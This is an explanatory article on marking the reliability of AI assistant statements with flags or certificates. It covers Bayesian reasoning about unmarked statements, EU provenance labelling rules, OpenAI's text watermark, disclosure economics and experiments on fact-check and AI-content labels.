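# Flagging doubtful AI answers or certifying verified ones: negative labels and positive certificates compared

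## The two ways to mark what an AI assistant says

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluent prose that sounds much the same whether a statement is true or false. Developers can help by adding a *reliability mark*, which is any mark about whether a reader can rely on a statement. There are two kinds. A *flag*, or negative label, means that a statement is doubtful, speculative, disputed or false. A *certificate*, or positive certification, means that a statement has passed a stated check. A statement with neither is an *unmarked statement*, and flagging and certifying differ mainly in what they lead people to think of unmarked statements.

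Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant replies in five sentences, and a program compares each one with the official leaflets for the two drugs. The developer can then show the results in one of two ways.

| The assistant's sentence | With flags | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. | | Checked against leaflet |
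| It can also weaken the effect of lisinopril. | | Checked against leaflet |
| Together the two drugs can harm the kidneys. | | Checked against leaflet |
| Paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller for someone on lisinopril. | | |
| Three days of ibuprofen is too short a course to do any harm. | Doubtful | |

The leaflets in this example do not compare the two painkillers, so the program found nothing for or against the fourth sentence. With flags, that sentence is unmarked like the three that the leaflets support, and the woman will probably take it as equally sound. With certificates, it is unmarked like the bad advice about three days, so she has some reason to hesitate, even though the sentence and the evidence for it are the same. A flag also warns her off the fifth sentence, whereas with certificates she has to notice that a mark is missing. What she should infer from an unmarked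 sentence depends on how the checking works.

### The checker and its errors

The *checker* is the person, organisation or program whose judgement determines how a statement is marked. Its *coverage* is the share of all statements that it examines. Its *miss rate* is the share of examined false statements that it passes as sound, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of examined true statements that it judges unsound.

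For example, an assistant makes 200 statements, 20 of them false. The checker examines 100, of which 10 are false and 90 true, so its coverage is 50%. It passes 2 of the 10 false statements, a miss rate of 20%, and judges 9 of the 90 true statements unsound, a false-alarm rate of 10%. A developer using flags would mark the 17 statements that the checker judged unsound and leave 183 unmarked, while one using certificates would mark the 83 that it passed and leave 117 unmarked. Under both methods, the unmarked statements include the 100 that the checker didn't examine.

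The same mistake also looks different to the reader under each scheme. When a false statement is missed, a flag scheme leaves it without a warning, while a certificate scheme attaches an explicit assurance to it, and the reader can hold the issuer to account. When a true statement is wrongly doubted, a flag scheme puts a visible warning on it, while a certificate scheme only withholds a mark, which few people will notice.

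### Marks in today's assistants

Assistants already use several forms of mark, and some of them are hard to classify.

- Standing disclaimers: a fixed line near the chat box warns that the assistant makes mistakes. It flags every statement and so singles out none.
- Hedged wording: "probably" or "some studies suggest" is a flag in ordinary prose, which the model attaches to its own sentence.
- Confidence highlighting: colours on words or sentences act as flags at the low end of the scale and as rough certificates at the high end.
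- Citations: a link after a sentence looks like a certificate, but it shows only where to look unless someone has compared the sentence with the source.
- "Verified" badges: a tick or seal is a full certificate if the reader can find out what the check was.
- Machine-checked proofs: in mathematics and software, a proof-checking program goes through every step of a formal argument. This is the strictest certificate available, though it covers the formal statement, which may differ from what the user meant to ask.

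### What a flag can mean

"Doubtful", the flag on the three-day sentence, covers at least six different findings, and a sensible reader would respond to them differently.

The checker may have evidence that a statement is *false*, as it would for a claim that ibuprofen lowers blood pressure, and the reader should then disregard the statement. If the checker has searched and found no evidence either way, the statement is *unsupported*. The three-day sentence is unsupported if none of the checker's sources gives a safe number of days, and a reader who cares about the answer can ask a pharmacist. A statement is *uncertain* when evidence exists but does not settle the matter. An estimate of how many people on both drugs develop kidney trouble would be uncertain if studies gave widely different figures.

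*Speculative* statements go beyond the evidence, often on purpose, as when the assistant guesses that new running shoes caused the knee pain. *Contested* statements are ones that competent people disagree about. They aren't necessarily uncertain, because a checker can be fairly confident even when experts disagree. Lastly, a statement can be *out of date*, such as a maximum dose that was right until the manufacturer revised the leaflet.

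Putting the same orange line under all six hides most of the checker's findings from readers. Confusing "unsupported" with "false" probably does the most harm, because a checker with a small library will fail to find support for many true statements, and readers who take the flag to mean "false" will reject them.

### Statements that nobody can certify as true

Some statements resist certification however good the checker is. Consider three that an assistant might make to a doctor:

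- a forecast: regulators will strengthen the kidney warning on ibuprofen by 2029;
- a moral claim: doctors should respect a competent adult's refusal of life-saving treatment;
- a new hypothesis: differences in gut bacteria explain why some patients tolerate the two drugs together.

The forecast is about an event that has not happened. The moral claim may well be true, as many philosophers would say, but no test exists that both sides of a moral dispute would accept as settling it. Nobody has yet run the experiments needed to test the hypothesis.

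Flags can mark all three, because each fits one of the kinds of doubt just described. The forecast is uncertain, the moral claim is contested and the hypothesis is speculative. A scheme with only certificates leaves them unmarked, along with plain errors and statements that the checker never reached. This is a loss for anyone who uses an assistant to think with, because a promising hypothesis and an invented dosage would look the same on the page. A *three-state scheme* avoids this by combining flags and certificates with a clearly announced "not checked" state.

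Certificates can still be useful here, because a certificate means that a statement has passed a stated check, which need not be a check of truth. A checker can certify that the assistant reports a source accurately, for example that a named forecaster gave the new warning a 30% chance, that a medical association's code contains the duty to respect refusals, or that a particular paper proposes the bacterial explanation. For forecasts, the checker can also certify the forecaster's *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct statements. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

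The drawback is that the certificate now applies to a different statement, "this paper proposes that gut bacteria matter". A reader who sees a tick beside it may come away believing that gut bacteria matter. Wording such as "quoted accurately" makes that misreading less likely than a tick alone does.

### Reliability and provenance

A *provenance label*, such as "AI-generated", shows who or what made the content. A reader who thinks AI text is wrong more often than human text may treat the label as a clue, but it doesn't mark any particular statement as true or false. The sentence about ibuprofen and blood pressure is equally true whether a pharmacist or a chatbot wrote it.

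European law on marking AI output deals mostly with provenance. The main provision, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with allowances for smaller firms.

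Systems on the market before 2 August had a grace period for the machine-readable marking only. It ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A Code of Practice sets out the practical steps. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice of 10 June, describes the code as voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged it adequate, so a company that signs can rely on its measures to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The European Commission (2026), in its July guidelines on Article 50, suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information.

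### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI signed the code, and its response to the marking duty shows how much a provenance mark can differ from a reliability mark. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which OpenAI published on 5 October 2026, introduced a watermark for text but described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

The textGrain watermark changes how the model chooses tokens, the words and pieces of words it writes with. At each step, the model assigns a likelihood to every possible next token. The watermarking system makes several adjusted sets of these likelihoods, each favouring different tokens, that average out to the original. A secret key selects one set, and the model draws its next token at random from that set. Readers see nothing unusual in the text, but someone with the key can later test whether a passage follows the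 secret pattern more often than expected by chance.

OpenAI writes on its help page that provenance signals "do not guarantee that content is accurate". A detected watermark is evidence that an OpenAI tool probably processed the text, but it does not show how much of the text the model wrote or whether the model only edited a person's draft. The absence of a watermark proves little, since the text may have come from another company's model or from ChatGPT, which does not watermark text by default for users outside the EU.

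Detection also fails often. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's results for a detector set to mistake about 1% of unwatermarked passages for watermarked ones. It detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Across the EU's 24 official languages, OpenAI found detection rates ranging from 69.0% for Spanish to 42.2% for Romanian before it strengthened the signal for languages with lower rates.

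The result on mathematics is poor because this kind of watermark needs several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that very factual or precise answers have fewer of them, so the signal tends to be weakest where readers most want to know whether the content is right. The code also requires no watermark on text under 200 tokens, and the ibuprofen answer is only about fifty words long. Even if it had one, the woman couldn't test for it, because OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved research and similar institutions.

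### When a missing label acts as a certificate

She does not get the visible label either. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked for it. The labelling duty does not apply to the summary because it is not published. If a clinic put the ibuprofen answer on its public website, the clinic would have to label the text as AI-generated unless it qualified for an exemption, because public health is a matter of public interest.

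That exemption brings reliability back into a rule about provenance. A publisher must meet two conditions to qualify. First, the text must have had human review or editorial control. For the European Commission, human review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, quick approval and automated review do not count, so a program cannot serve as the checker, however low its miss rate. Second, a person or organisation must hold legal responsibility for the publication, with contact details that the public can easily find. The exemption lapses if someone has an AI system make substantive changes after the sign-off.

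Suppose a visitor to the clinic's website somehow knows that an AI system wrote the page, and sees no label. If the clinic obeys the law, a competent human has checked the facts and the clinic is responsible for them. The missing label is then a tacit certificate. A label is likewise a tacit flag that nobody has done such a review, but a weak one, since a cautious publisher may also label reviewed text.

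The tacit certificate works only if visitors know who or what wrote a page, though, and they seldom do. Human-written text needs no label, whether or not anyone checked it, and neither does AI text published before 2 August 2026. A visitor who finds the ibuprofen advice without a label could be reading AI text that a pharmacist has checked, something a receptionist wrote from memory, or AI text that the law requires to be labelled.

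## What a reader should infer from an unmarked statement

A missing flag or certificate is hard to interpret on its own, because its value as evidence depends on how much the checker examines and how often it errs. Given numbers for both, a reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, to calculate exactly how much the missing mark should change their confidence in the statement.

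### The chance that a statement is true, mark by mark

Let p be the share of the assistant's statements that are true, c the coverage, a the false-alarm rate and b the miss rate. Assume for now that the checker picks statements without regard to whether they are true, and that it either passes each one it picks or judges it unsound. A search that finds no evidence for or against a statement, like the one for the sentence about paracetamol, counts as no examination.

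Under flags, a true statement gets a mark only if the checker examines it and wrongly doubts it, which has probability ca. It therefore stays unmarked with probability 1 − ca. A false statement gets a flag if the checker examines it and catches it, so it stays unmarked with probability 1 − c(1 − b). Weighting these by the shares of true and false statements gives:

P(true | unmarked, flags) = p(1 − ca) / [p(1 − ca) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − b))]

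The top line is the share of all statements that are both true and unmarked, and the bottom line is the share that are unmarked. The same reasoning gives the other cases:

- P(true | flagged) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)]
- P(true | certified) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]
- P(true | unmarked, certificates) = p(1 − c(1 − a)) / [p(1 − c(1 − a)) + (1 − p)(1 − cb)]
- P(true | "not checked", three-state scheme) = p

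Coverage does not appear in the formulas for flagged and certified statements. The reader knows that the checker examined any marked statement, so it doesn't matter how much else the checker examined. But coverage matters a great deal for unmarked statements under either two-state scheme.

### One checker, three displays

Suppose that 90% of an assistant's statements are true, and that its checker has a coverage of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. Out of 2,000 statements, 1,800 are true and 200 false. The checker's results look like this:

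| Checker's result | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged unsound | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| Passed | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
| Not examined | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A three-state scheme lets readers tell all three rows apart. Flags mark only the first row, which leaves 1,875 statements in the other two unmarked, of which 1,755 (93.6%) are true. Certificates mark only the second row, which leaves 1,125 statements in the first and third unmarked, of which 945 (84%) are true.

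The checker does the same work under all three schemes. But if the woman with the sore knee knew these rates, she should give the unmarked sentence about paracetamol a 93.6% chance of being true under flags, 84% under certificates and 90% under a three-state scheme.

The checker wrongly flags only one true statement in twenty, but true statements are so much more common than false ones that they make up more than a third of those flagged. If the assistant improved until 99% of its statements were true and the checker stayed the same, about 86% of the flagged statements would be true. As the assistant improves, the checker's false-alarm rate has to fall for a flag to be useful. Certificates don't have this problem, since 99.8% of the statements certified for the improved assistant would be true.

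The direction of these shifts does not depend on the exact numbers, provided that the checker flags a larger share of the false statements it examines than of the true ones (a < 1 − b), as any checker worth using does. A missing flag is then evidence for the statement, and a missing certificate is evidence against it.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) prove this result in *The Implied Truth Effect* for news headlines when fact-checkers put warnings on some of them. In their model, a reader who follows Bayes' rule will believe headlines without warnings more than before, whatever the reader's prior belief or assumptions about coverage and errors. They call this rise the *implied truth effect*. Adding "verified" tags to headlines that pass the check reduces the effect to zero, just as the three-state scheme brings the unmarked sentence back to exactly 90%.

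### Readers who misread the missing mark

David Rand, one of Pennycook's co-authors, calls the readers' inference "perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, and it is, up to a point. In the worked example, a missing flag justifies raising confidence from 90% to 93.6%, but a reader who takes "unmarked" to mean "checked and passed" will raise it to 97.7%. In one experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, 38.3% of the participants who saw only warnings thought untagged headlines had been checked and verified.

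The gap matters in use, even though it looks small. The mistaken reader expects about 43 false statements among the 1,875 unmarked ones, but there are 120. If errors are independent, an answer of ten unmarked statements has a 52% chance of being entirely correct, while this reader would estimate 79%.

Readers can misread a missing certificate in two ways. They may ignore its absence and keep their initial 90% confidence in the statement, or they may assume the statement failed the check. The next table compares these mistakes at the original coverage and at 10% coverage, which is more realistic if a person has to do each check.

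| Misreading | Reader's belief | Correct figure, 50% coverage | Correct figure, 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag means "checked and passed" | 97.7% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| No certificate means nothing | 90% | 84% | 89.3% |
| No certificate means "checked and failed" | 36% | 84% | 89.3% |

The misreading of flags gets worse as coverage falls. With 10% coverage, 184 of the 1,975 unmarked statements are false, about four times as many as the mistaken reader expects. The page also has only 25 flags instead of 125, which a careless reader may take as a sign of quality.

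When few statements have certificates, by contrast, the absence of one is weak evidence, and a reader who ignores it misjudges the statement's chance of being true by less than one percentage point. The more serious mistake is to reject every statement without a certificate, which would discard 1,825 statements, of which 1,629 are true.

### Which statements the checker chooses

All these figures assume that the checker's choice of statements is unrelated to their truth, which is seldom the case with real checkers. If a checker with time for 1,000 statements starts with the most suspicious, those 1,000 might include 150 of the 200 false ones. The statements it never reaches would then be true 95% of the time, so "not checked" would be weak evidence that a statement is true.

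A checker that relies on a library of documents probably has the opposite bias, because it can examine only what the documents cover, and an assistant is most likely to get widely documented facts right. If only 50 of the 1,000 statements it examines are false, the unexamined statements are true 85% of the time. The sentence about paracetamol is one of those unexamined statements. A developer who announces a "not checked" state should therefore also explain how the checker selects statements.

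### Unravelling: why silence should give bad sellers away

So far we have treated coverage as a fixed number. But sellers in a market decide what to reveal, so their silence may be deliberate. Economists have a well-known argument that sellers should not gain from staying silent.

Suppose five sellers each have a box of apples, and the boxes hold 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 apples. Each seller knows how many apples are in their box, but buyers cannot see inside and pay $1 for each apple they expect to find. Sellers may label their boxes truthfully or leave them blank.

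1. If every box is blank, buyers expect the average of 60 apples and pay $60. The seller with 100 apples does better by labelling the box and getting $100.
2. Buyers now know that a blank box does not hold 100. The average of the other four is 50, so the seller with 80 apples adds a label too.
3. The average of the remaining three is 40, and the seller with 60 labels the box.
4. The last two average 30, and the seller with 40 labels the box.
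5. Only the box with 20 apples is still blank. Buyers work this out and pay $20, so its seller gains nothing by staying silent.

*Unravelling* is the prediction that all but the worst sellers will disclose their quality, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. In a "lemons" market, buyers who cannot judge quality pay an average price, which drives out sellers whose goods are better than average. Certification gives those sellers an alternative to leaving. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, describes this process as unravelling "from the top down".

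The result holds even without competition. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist whose boxes could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. Knowing this, the monopolist does best to reveal the exact number.

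Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

If the argument carried over to AI answers, certificates alone would be enough. Developers would certify every statement they could, and readers could safely treat the rest as bad. But many sellers in ordinary markets stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, takes up why as one of its three main theoretical questions. The argument rests on several premises, and most of them are doubtful for AI answers.

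### Is disclosure cheap?

Suppose that labelling a box costs $15. The sellers with 100, 80 and 60 apples still label theirs. The seller with 40 would keep only $25 after paying for the label, but would get $30 by leaving the box blank, because buyers cannot tell it from the box with 20. Unravelling stops there, so buyers can no longer infer that a blank box holds only 20 apples.

Displaying a tick beside an AI answer costs almost nothing, but the check behind it may be expensive. A program can quickly compare a sentence with a medicine leaflet, but a pharmacist must be paid to review it, and a machine-checked proof first needs a formal statement of the claim. Developers will leave many true statements uncertified because nobody would pay to check them, so a missing certificate reflects the price of the check as much as the quality of the statement.

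The reader's attention is also limited. Milgrom describes a case where the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest fact reported. Similarly, a developer who wants an uncluttered page might show only five ticks when thirty statements have passed. A reader who treated the other twenty-five, unmarked statements as failures would be wrong.

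### Can readers verify what the seller discloses?

Grossman requires that outsiders can easily check a disclosure after the sale. A diamond's weight meets this requirement, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world does not, because nobody has defined "best". A detailed account of the doctor's research would be more precise, but a patient might need years of medical training to follow it.

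"Checked against leaflet" passes this test reasonably well, since the woman can open the leaflet and look for the sentence. A bare tick, or the word "reliable", is closer to the doctor's boast. Any developer can add one at no risk, so a reader can infer little from its presence or absence.

Grossman shows that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when buyers cannot verify quality. It is hard to prove that a car is well built but easy to see when it breaks down, so a maker of good cars can promise to pay for breakdowns. Buyers then treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. An AI company could likewise promise compensation for certified statements that turn out to be false. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the harm from a wrong answer about drugs also depends on what the user told the assistant and did afterwards.

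Certificates are also sometimes wrong. In the worked example, 2.3% of certified statements are false. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certification prevents complete separation of good sellers from bad. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* replies that complete separation is possible once the model includes the buyers' decision whether to buy. A moderate error rate therefore doesn't necessarily defeat the unravelling argument.

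### Do readers know what could have been disclosed?

Apple buyers know how large the box is and that the seller has counted the apples. The result depends heavily on the second fact. Suppose five more sellers join the original five, each with a box of uncounted apples that holds 60 on average. Labels are free again. The sellers who know they have 100, 80 or 60 apples label their boxes. Buyers will pay about $51 for a blank box, since it probably comes from someone who never counted, so the sellers with 40 and 20 apples stay silent.

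Milgrom rules this out by assuming that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". No reader of AI answers can do that. The developer doesn't know which of the assistant's statements are true until a checker examines them, and an outsider can't tell whether one has. This is why 84% of the uncertified statements in the worked example are true. The 125 that the checker judged unsound are mixed in with 1,000 that it never examined, so extreme scepticism towards all 1,125 would be a mistake.

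Publishing the coverage would help, and a three-state scheme goes further by showing which statements the checker skipped. But readers still have to trust the "not checked" label. A developer who quietly moved the failed statements into that group would turn the scheme back into plain certification, and "not checked" statements would be correct 84% of the time instead of 90%. Logs that an outside auditor can inspect would make this harder.

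### Are readers sceptical enough?

Even if the other premises held, unravelling would require readers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Withholding persisted because it worked: many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders kept back, at least without repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

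The game is much simpler than a conversation with an assistant, and its senders stood to gain from withholding information, whereas an AI statement may lack a certificate for innocent reasons. The finding about feedback probably still applies, though, which is discouraging. Someone who buys apples can open the box and count them, but the woman who takes paracetamol on the assistant's advice will probably never learn whether it was the safer choice, so she has few chances to find out how much a missing certificate should worry her. Programmers get better feedback, because when code fails to run they discover the error within minutes.

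Misreading missing marks also affects a developer's incentives. Marks cannot change the average trust of readers who infer correctly. In the worked example, their belief averages 90% across all the statements under every scheme, because higher trust in some statements offsets lower trust in others. Under certificates, readers who ignore missing marks believe certified statements at 97.7% and everything else at 90%, an average of 93.4%. Under flags, the same readers average only 86.6%, because they lower their trust in flagged statements and don't raise it for the others. Readers who treat a missing flag as a pass, however, average 93.9%. A company that wants users to trust its assistant can therefore gain when users ignore missing certificates or treat missing flags as passes, and it has little commercial reason to correct them.

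## Fact-check tags and AI-content labels: what marking some items does to the rest

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began putting a "Disputed" tag under the headlines of news stories that outside fact-checkers had rejected. Stories that passed looked the same as the far larger number that nobody had checked. Researchers have since measured how often people mistake a missing tag for a pass, first with fact-check tags and later with labels on AI-generated content.

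### What "Disputed" tags did to the other headlines

Pennycook and colleagues proved that the implied truth effect follows from Bayes' rule and ran two experiments to see whether people show it. In the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 fabricated. A control group saw no tags. Everyone else saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the fabricated headlines.

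On a scale from 0 to 100, fabricated headlines averaged 22.0 in the control group and 18.7 with a tag. Fabricated headlines without a tag rose to 22.9, and true headlines, which were never tagged, rose from 53.0 to 54.2. Overall, untagged headlines gained about a third as much as tagged ones lost. Both effects are small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag or didn't understand it. When the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

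The participants' ratings moved by only about one point, but they did not know how many headlines were true or how many of the false ones were tagged. Someone who knew this would have reacted much more strongly, because tagging six fabricated headlines leaves 18 untagged, 12 of them true, which raises an untagged headline's chance of being true from 50% to 67%.

The spillover was also partly useful, because true headlines gained from it too. Averaged over tagged and untagged items, fabricated headlines lost 1.2 points and true ones gained 1.2, so the tags made people slightly better at telling them apart. The tags worked about twice as well on false headlines that suited the participant's own politics as on those that didn't, so they did not backfire for political reasons.

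### Adding "TRUE" stamps

For the second experiment, in February 2019, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 1,568 people who were willing to share political content on social media and asked which of 32 headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. This time the flag was hard to miss, with the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The researchers also told participants that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had checked 75% of the headlines.

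One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw both those stamps and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table gives the percentage of headlines that each group would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
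| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

In the group that saw only flags, a flag nearly halved the sharing of a false headline, but people shared the four unflagged false headlines more than if there had been no flags. The increase for unflagged headlines in this group was statistically indistinguishable from the increase from a "TRUE" stamp in the other group.

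The researchers told the group with both stamps that unstamped headlines were unchecked, so the scheme had three states. In this group, the implied truth effect reversed slightly. 16.0% thought that someone had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 38.3% of the group that saw only flags. Those in the flags-only group who believed the unstamped headlines were verified were right about 12 of the 20, which had passed a check, but wrong about the other eight.

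Across stamped and unstamped headlines together, participants would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines with no stamps, 21.1% with flags alone and 17.0% with both flags and certificates. For true headlines, the figures were 40.9%, 44.5% and 43.3%. The gap between true and false was therefore 11 percentage points without stamps, 23 with flags and 26 with both, so flags accounted for most of the increase and certificates added a little.

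The certificates made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked. Bayes' rule predicts no change for these headlines, so something besides belief was probably involved, such as worry about what friends would think of an unverified story. No group saw "TRUE" stamps alone, so the experiment cannot show how certificates perform without flags.

### Specific tags and general warnings

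A platform can also warn people about false news in general. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues compared such a warning with tags on particular headlines. In May 2017 they recruited 2,994 Americans, most of whom rated three true and six false headlines. Some saw tags on four of the false headlines, which read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Some participants first read a general warning modelled on the tips for spotting false news that Facebook had shown its users that spring.

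Participants judged 29% of the false headlines to be somewhat or very accurate when they saw no tag or warning. The "Disputed" tag lowered this to 19%, and "Rated false" lowered it to 16%. A plainly worded flag therefore works better than a vague one, at least for marking a story as false.

The general warning had a much smaller effect on false headlines, lowering their rated accuracy by 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.24 for "Disputed" and 0.34 for "Rated false". It also lowered the rating of true headlines by 0.12 points, so it didn't help people tell true from false. One would expect this of a warning that doesn't identify specific errors. The drop for true headlines disappeared among people who also saw "Rated false" tags, perhaps because the tags showed them which headlines to doubt. The standing disclaimer near an AI assistant's chat box is also a general warning,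 usually without such tags beside it.

Clayton and colleagues found no statistically significant spillover, but their experiment is poor evidence against the one Pennycook's team reported. False headlines without a tag gained 0.02 points when others had a "Disputed" tag and 0.04 when others had "Rated false". On a 100-point scale these are gains of 0.7 and 1.3 points, about the same as the 1.1 points in Pennycook's first experiment. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size.

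### Labels on AI-generated content

People often treat "AI-generated" as a flag, although it is a provenance label. This is partly reasonable for images, because a generated picture of an event is not evidence that the event took place.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several label wordings on misleading AI-generated images. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the depicted events by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Every image was both AI-generated and misleading, so the experiment could not show how labels affect real photographs or true claims.

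Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the AI images, a second group saw "Misleading" on three of them, and a third saw no labels. Participants then said whether the event in each picture had really happened.

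Both labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, or 9 points out of 100, and the wording made no detectable difference. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points, about a fifth as much. It rose by 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to establish that the two differ. If the pattern holds, most of this spillover is justified, because labelling some of the fakes makes an unlabelled picture more likely to be real.

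The inference fails when a real photograph accompanies a false claim. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this by asking 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge true and false claims in posts with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels helped people reject false claims illustrated by AI images, raising the share correctly rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%.

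On other posts, the labels made people more likely to disbelieve true claims illustrated with AI images and to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Across all posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw none, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 on a measure where zero means pure guessing. Even so, 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

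Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that participants in every group were more likely to reject true claims than to accept false ones. They suggest that platforms certify authentic material as well, and point to YouTube, which shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when a video's metadata confirms its origin. Certificates would help with doubts about whether a picture is real, but they might worsen the error that the experiment uncovered, because a real photograph with a false caption could also receive one.

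The largest of these studies, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, found both side effects in two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on AI images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. Labelling only some images also made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic.

### Where the results conflict

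The evidence on AI labels for text is less consistent. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. A note that ChatGPT had written the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale. The note also made readers less interested in the policy, but no less supportive of it. Readers did not become more worried about online misinformation in general, so the label did not act as a general warning. The label had less effect on readers who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

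Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes an experiment with about 1,500 Americans. AI labels did not significantly change how persuasive or accurate people found policy arguments, or whether they would share them. The label attributed the text to an "expert AI model", and the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI.

The Debrief reports that, in an experiment with more than 400 people, disclosing that AI had helped to write science posts made correct posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. None of the other experiments here found that a label made falsehoods more believable, and this one had the fewest participants, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

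It is also uncertain whether labelling some text as AI-generated changes how readers judge unlabelled text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of headlines, by Altay and Gilardi, found no such effect. One plausible reason is that readers learn much less from an "AI-generated" label on a sentence than from one on a picture. A generated photograph of a flood is fake, but a generated sentence about a flood can be true, so readers who see that difference have little reason to trust unlabelled text more.

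### What replaced Meta's fact-checkers in the United States

Since 7 April 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used third-party fact-checkers only outside the United States, according to *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025). In the United States, it relies on Community Notes, a system that began on Twitter (now X) and lets volunteers write the flags.

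On X, a contributor who thinks a post needs comment writes a note with an explanation and links to sources, and classifies the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate how helpful the note is. An algorithm combines the ratings, and the note appears under the post only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful.

*Fact-check?* (2026) points out that this procedure can never display a certificate. X stopped giving a status to "not misleading" notes in March 2022, after finding that raters often called them unhelpful because the post didn't need a note. It resumed rating them later that year, but they still cannot reach the "Helpful" status that would put them under a post. X therefore collects some positive findings without displaying them, so a post that volunteers have checked and found sound looks the same as one that nobody has checked.

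Community notes have an advantage over a bare tag because they explain what is wrong. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews experiments in which people trusted the notes more than flags without context, whatever their politics.

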